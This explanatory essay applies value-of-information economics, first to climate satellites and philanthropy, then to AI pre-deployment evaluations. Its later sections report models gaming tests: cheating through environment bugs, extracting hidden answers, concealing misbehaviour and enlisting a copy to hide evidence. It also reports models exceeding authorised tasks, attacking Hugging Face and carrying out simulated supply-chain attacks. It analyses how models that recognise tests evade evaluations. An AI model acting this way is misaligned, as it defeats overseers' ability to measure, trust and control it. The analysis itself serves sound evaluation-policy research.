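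A lower chance of a prompt switch reduces the system's value proportionally, but the value is high enough that the system can pay for itself even if a switch is unlikely. If the system costs $250 billion, it breaks even when the chance of a prompt switch is just under 3% at a 3% discount rate, or about 23% at a 5% rate. Any errors in the damage figures would also affect these break-even points.

The estimate also depends on the default policy. Cooke and colleagues assume that governments do nothing until the trigger, which is unlikely to be the best policy under uncertainty. At a 3% discount rate, switching to the 2.5°C path has a net benefit of $51 trillion if CLARREO triggers the switch and $43 trillion if existing satellites do. Switching earlier is therefore better on average, and a government that adopted a moderate path in 2020, without waiting for either, might gain more than CLARREO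 offers. If so, part of the value of early knowledge comes from avoiding the losses of a bad default policy, as in Peck and Teisberg's first study.

Cooke and colleagues reply that the trigger is a way to measure what information is worth, "not a prediction of societal behavior". They compare it to a thought experiment in physics that nobody can carry out but that still helps guide research. Information has value only if someone uses it, so any valuation must assume some use. They also show that CLARREO's value stays far above its cost across a wide range of thresholds, confidence levels and launch dates.

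This is a good defence of the method as a way to compare instruments. If governments are equally likely to act on cloud and temperature measurements, that probability reduces both values by the same factor, so their order stays the same. It is a weaker defence of the claim that a dollar invested returns $50, because that figure depends on what governments will do. According to the webinar slides, even an error of a factor of five would leave a return of at least 10 to 1. But a 10% chance of switching would reduce the value by a factor of ten. The slides do include the caveat that the value would be lower if countries cut emissions much faster than expected or if renewable energy suddenly became much cheaper, since governments would then have less need of a trigger.

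### What became of CLARREO

The US National Academies had recommended CLARREO as a priority for NASA, but the full mission has never flown. Minutes of a NASA advisory committee record a delay of at least three years (NASA, 2011). The National Academies later reported that cost estimates had tripled and that NASA had deferred the mission indefinitely. According to *NASA Cuts 2 Earth Science Missions on White House Orders*, the agency expected its Earth science budget to stay flat at $1.8 billion a year until at least 2016. Richard Anthes, who had co-chaired the committee that made the recommendations, was disappointed but preferred deferring two missions to making cuts in all of them. Cooke and Wielicki's first valuation appeared two years later.

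In 2016, NASA began work on a smaller mission, CLARREO Pathfinder, to test the technology on the International Space Station. It planned to launch the mission in 2020. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What NASA Earth Missions are on the Chopping Block?* describes a president's budget that proposed cancelling it, but the project survived. It launched in May 2026, according to DTU Space's *DTU technology key to new climate mission on the International Space Station* (2026). NASA's *CLARREO Pathfinder* (2026) announced the mission's first measurements that July. NASA now says the "C" in CLARREO stands for "Calibration" instead of "Climate".

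Pathfinder measures reflected sunlight and can help calibrate other satellites, but it was planned to operate for only two years. By the formula above, a trend measured over two years is about 32 times as uncertain as one measured over twenty. Pathfinder can show that the method works in orbit, but establishing a climate trend would require a series of successors. In the cloud study, starting the full system in 2040 instead of 2020 reduced its value from $19.9 trillion to about $8.3 trillion at a 3% discount rate.

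## Building the same calculation for AI

An economist who estimates the value of climate information can take most of the inputs from an integrated assessment model. AI has no standard model of this kind, so an analyst must find or choose each input separately.

| Input | In the climate studies | For AI safety | Basis for the AI input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision, and someone who makes it | A planner sets a carbon tax or an emissions path | A developer or regulator decides whether to release a system, or a funder chooses between research projects | The analyst's choice |
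| Uncertain states and their probabilities | Distributions for climate sensitivity and damages | The chance that a system is unsafe | Judgment, including surveys of researchers |
| Payoffs | A damage function and the cost of cutting emissions | The benefits of the system, and the harm if it is unsafe | Usable estimates for deaths, judgment for most other harms |
| A default policy | The best hedge, or business as usual | What the developer would do without the information | Judgment |
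| A response to results | The planner chooses the best policy again | Whether a bad result would stop or change a release | Judgment |

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so an analyst can at least assign a dollar value to deaths. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Those estimates are for AI as a whole, but a developer needs a probability for the particular system it is about to release.

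The last two inputs are predictions about how organisations will behave, and they can matter more than the rest. Different assumptions about how governments would respond changed the estimated value of the CLARREO satellites from $9 trillion to zero.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a developer has a new system that has a 5% chance of being unsafe. Deploying it yields +1 if it is safe and −30 if it is unsafe, and holding it back yields 0. These numbers are invented.

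On average, deployment is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30, or −0.55, so a careful decision-maker holds the system back. If she could learn for certain whether it was safe, she would deploy it only in the 95% of cases where it is, for an expected value of 0.95. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.95 to her.

A decision-maker who would otherwise deploy the system has an expected payoff of −0.55, so the same information is worth 1.5 to him. The extra 0.55 is the expected loss from his bad default policy.

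Deployment pays only if the risk is below 1/31, or about 3.2%. The value of perfect information peaks at that threshold, at about 0.97. At a risk of 1%, a careful decision-maker would deploy, and perfect information would be worth 0.3. At 50%, she would hold back, and the information would be worth 0.5. The example uses a risk of 5%, which is close to the peak, so it favours research.

The unit can stand for any sum of money. If it is $1 billion, perfect information is worth $950 million to the careful decision-maker. The example leaves out intermediate options, such as a limited release, and assumes that the lost benefit is the only cost of holding back. Most importantly, no real test reveals for certain whether a system is safe.

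### Valuing research by the spending it redirects

A funder can sometimes value a study without putting a price on every outcome, by estimating how much more good the funder's later grants would do as a result. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) describes how GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities, uses this method. GiveWell spends about $10 million a year on new randomised trials.

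The slides for Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* give a worked example. GiveWell compares programmes with giving poor people cash. A trial costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of showing that a programme does 11 times as much good per dollar as cash. If it does, GiveWell will move $10 million a year for ten years to that programme from grants that do 10 times as much good per dollar as cash.

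Each year of redirected grants does as much extra good as another $10 million in cash. With a 30% chance of success, the expected gain is $3 million a year, or about $24 million over ten years after discounting. The trial therefore does about 12 times as much good per dollar as cash, slightly more than the grants it would displace. If the chance of success were below about 25%, GiveWell would do more good by making those grants than by funding the trial.

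Brown also describes two real trials. GiveWell gave $4 million for a trial of New Incentives, a programme in Nigeria that pays families to vaccinate their children. The programme raised the share of fully vaccinated children by 1.7 times GiveWell's previous best guess, and more than $100 million in further grants followed. The other trial tested No Lean Season, a programme that encouraged seasonal migration. The programme had no effect on migration in 2017 and a smaller effect in 2018 than in earlier trials, which roughly halved its estimated cost-effectiveness. GiveWell had contributed $250,000 to the trial, and would probably have given the programme $5 million a year if the trial had not been run.

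Research can also change the payoffs. After a survey of the people its programmes serve, GiveWell roughly doubled the weight it gives to preventing the death of a young child, relative to raising someone's income. It has since expanded this kind of work, and in 2025 it made 18 grants, totalling about $39 million, to inform later funding decisions.

GiveWell is well placed to make these estimates because it chooses the study, knows what it would do by default and decides how to use the result. A foundation that funds AI safety research has similar control over its grants, but it lacks a common measure, like GiveWell's comparison with cash transfers, of how much good a dollar does in each line of research.

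Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, offers one such measure for global catastrophic risks, among which he includes AI misuse and accidents. Published estimates of the value of preventing a catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, so he avoids putting a price on one and ranks ways of reducing risk by how much they lower the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar.

Research is then worth the most that a funder could pay for it without ending up with less risk reduction per dollar than she would have had anyway:

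(cost of the best option before research) × (its replacement's risk reduction ÷ its own) − (cost of the replacement)

For example, if research leads a funder to switch from one $10 billion programme to another that costs the same and removes 20% more risk, she could pay up to $2 billion for the research.

Barrett's illustration compares a $7.5 billion program to track and redirect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion program to store a year's food for everyone on Earth. Redirection helps only against asteroids that astronomers can see well in advance, while stored food also helps people survive a nuclear war or the impact of a dark comet. The table gives his results as the expected reduction in the annual probability of catastrophe for each trillion dollars spent.

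| Risks considered | Asteroid redirection | Food stockpile | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, comets and nuclear war | 40 in a million | 100 in a million | $2 billion |
| Asteroids and comets only | 40 in a million | 2 in a million | $400 million |

With nuclear war included, the stockpile looks better, but there is a 20% chance that redirection is more cost-effective. Without nuclear war, redirection looks better, with only a 0.1% chance that this is wrong. The $2 billion and $400 million values are about what one would get by counting only the cases in which research changes the choice. If Barrett calculated them this way, the $400 million is much less reliable than the $2 billion, because it depends on about ten of his 10,000 simulated cases, in each of which the funder would switch to a very expensive programme.

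A funder could use Barrett's method to choose, for example, between better evaluations and better security for AI systems. The funder would need a range for the cost of each and for the risk it would remove. For asteroids, Barrett could draw on sky surveys and estimates of how often large objects hit the Earth, but for AI both ranges would be mostly judgment. He also acknowledges that no single well-funded actor mainly aims to reduce catastrophic risk, so there may be no one to carry out the best option in his calculation.

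### Payoffs from the value of life

Jones puts a price on catastrophe by valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, a person would be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. The calculation excludes future generations.

In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. If they spend a share s of GDP on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

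s / (1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life)

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. His central case assumes a 1% risk over ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million combinations of assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them.

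The central result is hard to reconcile with its inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. The formula seems to compare a decade of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which would make the recommended spending much too high.

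The inputs still show how much the case for spending depends on the size of the risk. On Jones's assumptions, spending one year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, removes a quarter of the risk. That reduction is worth $25,000 a person if the risk is 1%, well below the cost, but $125,000 if the risk is 5%, the lower median in the survey of researchers.

Jones estimates the value of safety spending, not of information. He solves his model for each combination of assumptions as if people knew it was true, so nobody in the model learns anything. But his inputs can support a rough value-of-information calculation. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, and a government must spend either a year's GDP or nothing. The average benefit of spending is $75,000 a person, which is less than the cost, so without more information the government should spend nothing. If it learned the true risk first,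 it would spend only if the risk was 5%, for a net gain of $40,000 a person. Because the chance of that is 50%, the information is worth $20,000 a person. It would be worth less to a government that could hedge with a smaller programme.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a conclusion similar to Jones's about how much is at stake. It finds that even at the very low end of expert risk estimates, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI. The paper concludes that the world is investing far too little in safety. However, the 10% figure is what a guarantee of safety would be worth, and it does not show that spending the money on research would produce that guarantee.

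### How society might learn

The literature on AI adoption does include learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new, faster-growing one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back.

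In the model, society learns by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it has a fixed chance of appearing in each period, so each year without one lowers society's estimate of the chance that one is coming. Suppose society starts with an estimate of 5%, and a coming disaster would appear at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the estimate falls to about 1.9%.

A sector should adopt the technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss:

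immediate gain > (belief in a disaster) × (rate of appearance) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (value lost if stuck)

As the believed probability of a disaster falls, more sectors pass this test, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later. Faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption, because the harm it could do also grows. In an invented example, a new technology produces 10% more than the old one, society discounts the future at 6%, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. A disaster would do damage equal to 1.5 times the new technology's output, and a sector has a 50% chance of being stuck with the technology. If the new technology grows at 4% a year, a sector should adopt it once the believed probability of a disaster falls below 3.8%. If it grows at 5%, the threshold is 2.5%.

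Acemoglu and Lensman calculate the best speed of adoption but don't calculate what the learning is worth. An economist could find that value by comparing their best adoption path with the best path for a planner who never revises her beliefs. The answer would depend on their assumption that evidence arrives at the same speed no matter how many people use the technology.

Gans (2024) challenges that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. In his model, the more widely society adopts a harmful system in the first period, the more likely it is to discover the harm before the second.

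Suppose the payoffs in the illustrative example apply separately to each of two periods, and full deployment in the first reveals whether the system is safe. If the developer can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period, deployment has an expected payoff of −0.55 in the first period and +0.95 in the second. The total is +0.40 if both periods count equally, so the system is worth deploying even though it looks too risky in the first period alone. This holds as long as the second period counts at least 58% as much as the first. If withdrawal is impossible, the expected payoff over the two periods is −1.1, and the developer should hold back.

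Gans summarises how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption. A planner is optimistic if she would adopt the technology without learning more, and pessimistic if she would not.

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower if the planner is optimistic, possibly faster if she is pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if the planner is optimistic, no change if she is pessimistic |

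Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which a government may have time to notice and respond to. His case for faster adoption is much weaker if the first clear evidence of harm could be a catastrophe. Lab learning avoids that danger, but Gans points out that it may miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour around a technology. For instance, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have broad effects once millions of people use it.

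Gans derives the best rate of adoption and does not report a separate value of information, but the two are closely connected in the example. The 0.95 that the developer gains in the second period is the value of perfect information, and the 0.55 lost in the first is what the developer gives up to obtain it by deployment. A laboratory test that gave the same answer would be worth using if it took away less than 0.55. Gans also finds that investing in ways to limit harm makes learning by doing less valuable, much as geoengineering made it less valuable to know climate sensitivity.

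Knowledge about AI may also go out of date as systems change. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing to do safety research now with pausing later. Waiting can be better if stronger models make research more productive and early findings would lose their value before those models arrive, but it leaves society less protected in the meantime. If research is equally productive at both times and its findings stay valid, it is best to pause now.

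### Losses as large as extinction

If an unsafe system could cause human extinction, the loss in the example might be far greater than 30. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner deciding whether to develop AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year should go ahead only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. That threshold corresponds to a loss of about 356 in the example.

| Loss if the system is unsafe | Highest acceptable risk | Value of perfect information if the decision-maker would hold back | Value if she would deploy anyway |
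|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.2% | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| 356 | 0.28% | 0.95 | 17.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.95 | 50,000 |

Larger potential losses make information more valuable only to a decision-maker who would deploy the system without it. A careful decision-maker would already avoid the loss by not deploying, so she can gain only the benefit of deploying a system that proves safe. An estimate in the trillions based on the risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on a prediction that someone will act recklessly without the information. A very large potential loss can even make an imperfect test worthless to a careful decision-maker, because a good result might not lower her estimate of the risk enough for her to deploy.

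The size of the loss depends heavily on whether it includes people not yet born. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments could not base policy on a prominent argument from the interests of future generations, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending to prevent catastrophes. Critics can reply that this approach underestimates the loss because it leaves out most of the people affected.

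An analyst can produce a useful estimate without settling this dispute. In *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, Newberry values asteroid detection by what people could expect to gain from learning its results, and gives two estimates, one with a meaningful risk of human extinction and one without. An analyst could do the same for AI by reporting the value of information for several sizes of loss and showing how much of each value comes from a reckless default.

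### The developer's payoffs and society's

A developer deciding whether to deploy will normally use its own payoffs. Suppose it receives the full benefit of a safe system but bears only a tenth of the harm from an unsafe one, so its loss is 3 instead of 30. It expects to gain 0.80 from deployment, so it deploys. Perfect information is worth 0.15 to the developer, because it would avoid a 5% chance of losing 3. It is worth 1.5 to society, which would avoid a 5% chance of losing 30. The developer would therefore reject a study that provided this information at a cost of 0.5, even though the information is worth three times that to society.

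The developer will also deploy unless the probability that the system is unsafe is above 25%, while society would want it to stop at 3.2%. If a test raised that probability from 5% to 20%, the developer would still deploy because it would expect to gain 0.2, while society would expect to lose 5.2. A developer that profited even from an unsafe system would deploy even if it knew for certain that the system was unsafe.

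*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) sets out a method for choosing which AI projects a company should try first, by comparing the cost of each pilot with the expected value of what the company could learn from it. A pilot that records a system's errors but not its benefits provides no evidence of those benefits, though a company may still fund it to learn about the risks. This is the same value-of-information calculation, but it uses the company's payoffs, so a company following it could fund a pilot that protects profits and reject one that would mostly protect other people.

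Competition can widen the gap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that harms every competitor equally, whichever of them causes it, so the size of the harm does not affect when they deploy. Suppose that two developers have the same system, that an unsafe release by either would mean a loss of 30 for each, and that one is certain to deploy. The other's expected payoff is −0.55 if it gets the benefit of the release and −1.5 if its rival does, so it deploys too. Learning that the system is unsafe would not help it, because it cannot stop its rival. The information would be valuable only if both developers trusted it and could agree to hold back.

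In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms likewise adopt a risky technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. Sector-specific taxes could correct this. A government that cannot set them can still help by banning the technology in the sectors where it could cause the most harm until a disaster seems unlikely enough. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. These policies would affect the value of information differently. A tax that made developers pay for the harm they cause would give them a reason to act on bad news, whereas publicly funded research would produce more evidence without changing their incentives.

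## What AI evaluations would be worth

A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that a developer, or an outside group working with it, runs on an AI system before release. These tests cannot prove that a system is safe, so they cannot provide the perfect information in the illustrative example. To a careful decision-maker in that example, a test that flags 80% of unsafe systems is worth a little over half as much as perfect information, and a test that flags 40% is worth nothing. Events in 2026 show that test results sometimes change a release, but they provide much less evidence about how many unsafe systems the tests miss.

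### What an evaluation measures

Many evaluations measure capability, meaning what a system can do when it tries. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, focused on capability when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It reasoned that current models' limited skills do more than their good behaviour to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, but it expects behaviour to matter more as skills improve.

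METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, evaluators give the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. The result helps METR judge whether a model could automate AI research or copy itself and operate outside human control. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and considered the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor.

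Other evaluations examine what a model tends to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built a "honeypot" test, which gives a model very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks.

Developers also test the safeguards around a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help in tests designed to trick it into complying, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

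All of these tests produce scores, but a score affects a release only if someone decides which scores are bad enough to stop it. Once a developer sets that threshold, the evaluation has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, even if nobody knows what they are.

### The value of an imperfect test

In the example, a system has a 5% chance of being unsafe. Deploying it yields 1 if it is safe and −30 if it is unsafe, and holding it back yields 0. Suppose a test flags 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones.

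Of 1,000 such systems, 950 are safe and 50 are unsafe. The test passes 855 of the safe systems and 10 of the unsafe ones, and flags the rest. A system that passes therefore has a 1.2% chance of being unsafe, and a flagged system has a 30% chance. Deployment is worthwhile only up to a risk of 3.2%, so a careful decision-maker deploys the systems that pass and holds back the rest. She gains 855 and loses 300, for an average net gain of 0.555 per system tested. Without the test she would have held back every system, so the test is worth 0.555 per system to her.

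If the detection rate is only 40%, 30 unsafe systems pass the test, and deploying everything that passes gains 855 and loses 900. A pass lowers the risk from 5% to 3.4%, which is still too high to deploy. Her best choice is to hold the system back whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. If she deploys systems that pass anyway, she loses 0.045 per system tested and would have been better off without the test.

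In general, deploying only the systems that pass has an expected payoff of

(chance of safe) × (1 − false-alarm rate) × (benefit) − (chance of unsafe) × (1 − detection rate) × (loss)

The false-alarm rate is 10% throughout the table. The last column applies to someone who would deploy if there were no test but holds back any system the test flags.

| Detection rate | Risk after a pass | Value to a careful decision-maker | Value to someone who would deploy anyway |
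|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.855 | 1.405 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.555 | 1.105 |
| 60% | 2.3% | 0.255 | 0.805 |
| 40% | 3.4% | 0 | 0.505 |
| 10% | 5.0% | 0 | 0.055 |

For the careful decision-maker, the test has value only if its detection rate is above 43%. Each percentage point beyond that adds 0.015.

The bottom row describes a test that flags safe and unsafe systems equally often, so its results carry no information. It is still worth 0.055 to someone who would deploy anyway, because it stops one release in ten, and his releases do more harm than good on average. He would gain 0.55 by holding back every system without testing any, which is more than the 0.505 he gains from the test with 40% detection.

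These values also depend on the prior. The 40% test is useful to a careful decision-maker if the risk before testing is between about 0.8% and 4.8%, so a 5% risk is just outside the range. The 80% test is useful between about 0.4% and 13%. Below these ranges she would deploy even after a flag, and above them she would not deploy even after a pass.

A larger potential loss requires a higher detection rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* implies a loss of 356, and at that level a pass could justify deployment only if the test's detection rate exceeded 95%.

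### What the same test is worth to a developer

The developer in the previous section who bears only a tenth of the harm deploys by default and stops only if the risk is above 25%. A flag from the 80% test raises the estimated risk to 30%, so the developer would act on it, but the test is worth only 0.025 to the developer, compared with 1.105 to society. If the unit is $1 billion, the developer would pay up to $25 million for a test that is worth $1.1 billion to society.

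When the 40% test flags a system, the estimated risk rises to 17%. The developer would still deploy the system, so the test is worth nothing to the developer or to society. If a law required the developer to hold back flagged systems, society would gain 0.505 and the developer would lose 0.035. Requiring developers to run tests can therefore achieve little unless they must also act on the results.

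### What METR learned about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be to interpret a score. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task had ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Its time horizon estimate for the model depends on how it scores those attempts.

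| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If a developer required stronger safeguards above 40 hours, the model would pass under the standard method and fail under the other two. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

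An attempt in which a model cheats can reasonably be scored as a failure or as a success. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But finding and exploiting a bug takes skill, and that skill is relevant if the concern is that a model will break out of a restricted environment. METR avoided this choice by discarding such attempts, which left it with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

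METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In Hammitt and Shlyakhter's terms, the time-horizon test had low informativeness, because METR relied mainly on other evidence.

The evaluation was more informative about behaviour. METR itself observed the model cheating, and OpenAI told it about incidents of the model concealing misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that these faults were so visible, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. Less than a month later, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened. The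 attack shows that cheating in tests can be an early sign of harmful behaviour elsewhere, and it weakens the assumption that a developer will notice such behaviour quickly. It does not refute METR's judgment, which concerned catastrophic misalignment.

### Why detection rates are hard to measure

Evaluators need systems they know are unsafe to measure a detection rate, and systems they know are safe to measure a false-alarm rate. Medical researchers can check a screening test against later diagnoses, but AI developers have few confirmed cases of dangerous systems, and if they hold a system back, they may never learn whether it would have caused harm.

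METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no detection rate. OpenAI's honeypot results come closer to providing one, because they include a model that had already attacked another company. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

The 56% is the rate at which one model misbehaved, not the share of unsafe models that the test would flag. If evaluators flagged any model that misbehaved at least once in five independent runs, they would catch a model like GPT-5.6 Sol about 98% of the time. But OpenAI designed the test after seeing what that model had done, so catching the same behaviour again is weak evidence that the test would catch a different kind of failure.

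Astra's clean record is also limited evidence. If a model makes no attempts in 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A rate that high could produce many attempts once customers run the model millions of times.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in a different situation and found the opposite ranking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in a simulation, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. A developer would have considered Astra much safer than its predecessor if it had seen only the honeypot results, and more dangerous if it had seen only the institute's. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) says that a test measures behaviour only in the situations evaluators choose.

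The refusal rates have a similar limit. Astra's 91.5% resembles a detection rate for harmful requests rather than unsafe systems. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Partly for this reason, OpenAI adds other safeguards, including automatic classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts, so the refusal rate alone understates the total protection.

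### Systems that recognise a test

A test can also fail because the system detects that it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Such awareness is dangerous if it leads an unsafe system to behave well in the test and badly after release.

Suppose that half of unsafe systems recognise the test in the example and always pass it, while the test flags 80% of the other half. The test then detects 40% of unsafe systems, and its value to a decision-maker who knows this falls from 0.555 to zero. If she still believes the detection rate is 80%, she will deploy the systems that pass, expecting to gain 0.555 on average but losing 0.045.

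If every unsafe system recognises the test and passes it, the test flags only safe systems. Deploying whatever passes then has an expected payoff of −0.645, which is worse than deploying everything without a test.

METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Its concern is based partly on incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Astra's clean honeypot record is therefore not enough to establish whether Astra behaves better than its predecessor, as OpenAI believes, or is better at recognising a trap.

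Developers can make hidden misbehaviour easier to find. METR praises OpenAI for monitoring how its own staff's systems behave and for not penalising what a model writes in its *chain of thought*, the working notes it produces before answering. Penalising those notes could train a model to write notes that conceal misbehaviour. Interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings, could provide a second test that does not depend on the model's behaviour.

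METR also argues that an outside group cannot tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The blogger thezvi welcomes the commitment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thinks the access has fallen short of the promise, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

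### Whether results change a release

Evaluations have changed several releases since August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results, it had concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it then planned to release Astra with its most advanced hacking functions available only to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports.

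The illustrative example has no such middle option, and adding one changes the value of testing. Suppose a limited release provides half the benefit and a fifth of the harm, so it yields 0.5 if the system is safe and −6 if it is unsafe. Without a test, a careful decision-maker would choose it, for an expected payoff of 0.175. The 80% test is now worth 0.38 to her instead of 0.555, because she can already expect 0.175 without it. The value of the 40% test rises from zero to about 0.07. She still would not choose a full release if the system passed that test, but she would cancel the limited one if the test flagged the system. Weak evaluations are therefore more useful to developers that can adjust a release than to those that can only approve or stop it.

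In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and sometimes went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had performed worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. It had improved in other respects, such as persisting with difficult tasks. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

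This is the clearest example of a result that reversed a planned release, because OpenAI's default was to deploy. The case doesn't show whether the tests prevented serious harm, because OpenAI would have seen the same scores if the result was a false alarm and GPT-6.1 Astra would have been harmless in use. The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

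Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026, it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A poor evaluation result that would once have required a pause might therefore no longer do so. In November, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting harmful requests were not good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had also limited its own use of one model while it continued testing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the release pause from a six-week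 delay in training the next model, which Amodei said was not a response to a particular risk.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though METR and OpenAI had observed cheating and concealment in the model. METR had not judged the model dangerous enough to call for withholding it, so OpenAI was not ignoring a failed test. But the release shows that bad behaviour in an evaluation does not automatically count as a flag.

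We cannot estimate from these cases how often developers act on bad results, because developers learn of most results privately, and the public is more likely to hear about a cancelled release than about a disappointing score that changed nothing. The value of a test depends heavily on how often they act. For a developer who would otherwise deploy, all of the 80% test's value comes from stopping flagged systems, so the value falls from 1.105 to about 0.55 if he stops only half of them, and to 0.11 if he stops a tenth.

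Outside evaluators cannot force a developer to act, and they may not be free to publish what they find. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

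Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He proposes laws on testing and auditing. thezvi agrees that testing should be mandatory but points out that the leading developers already test their models, and asks what would make them act on the results. The example supports this objection, since making a test compulsory adds no value if the developer may ignore the result.

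### The costs of testing

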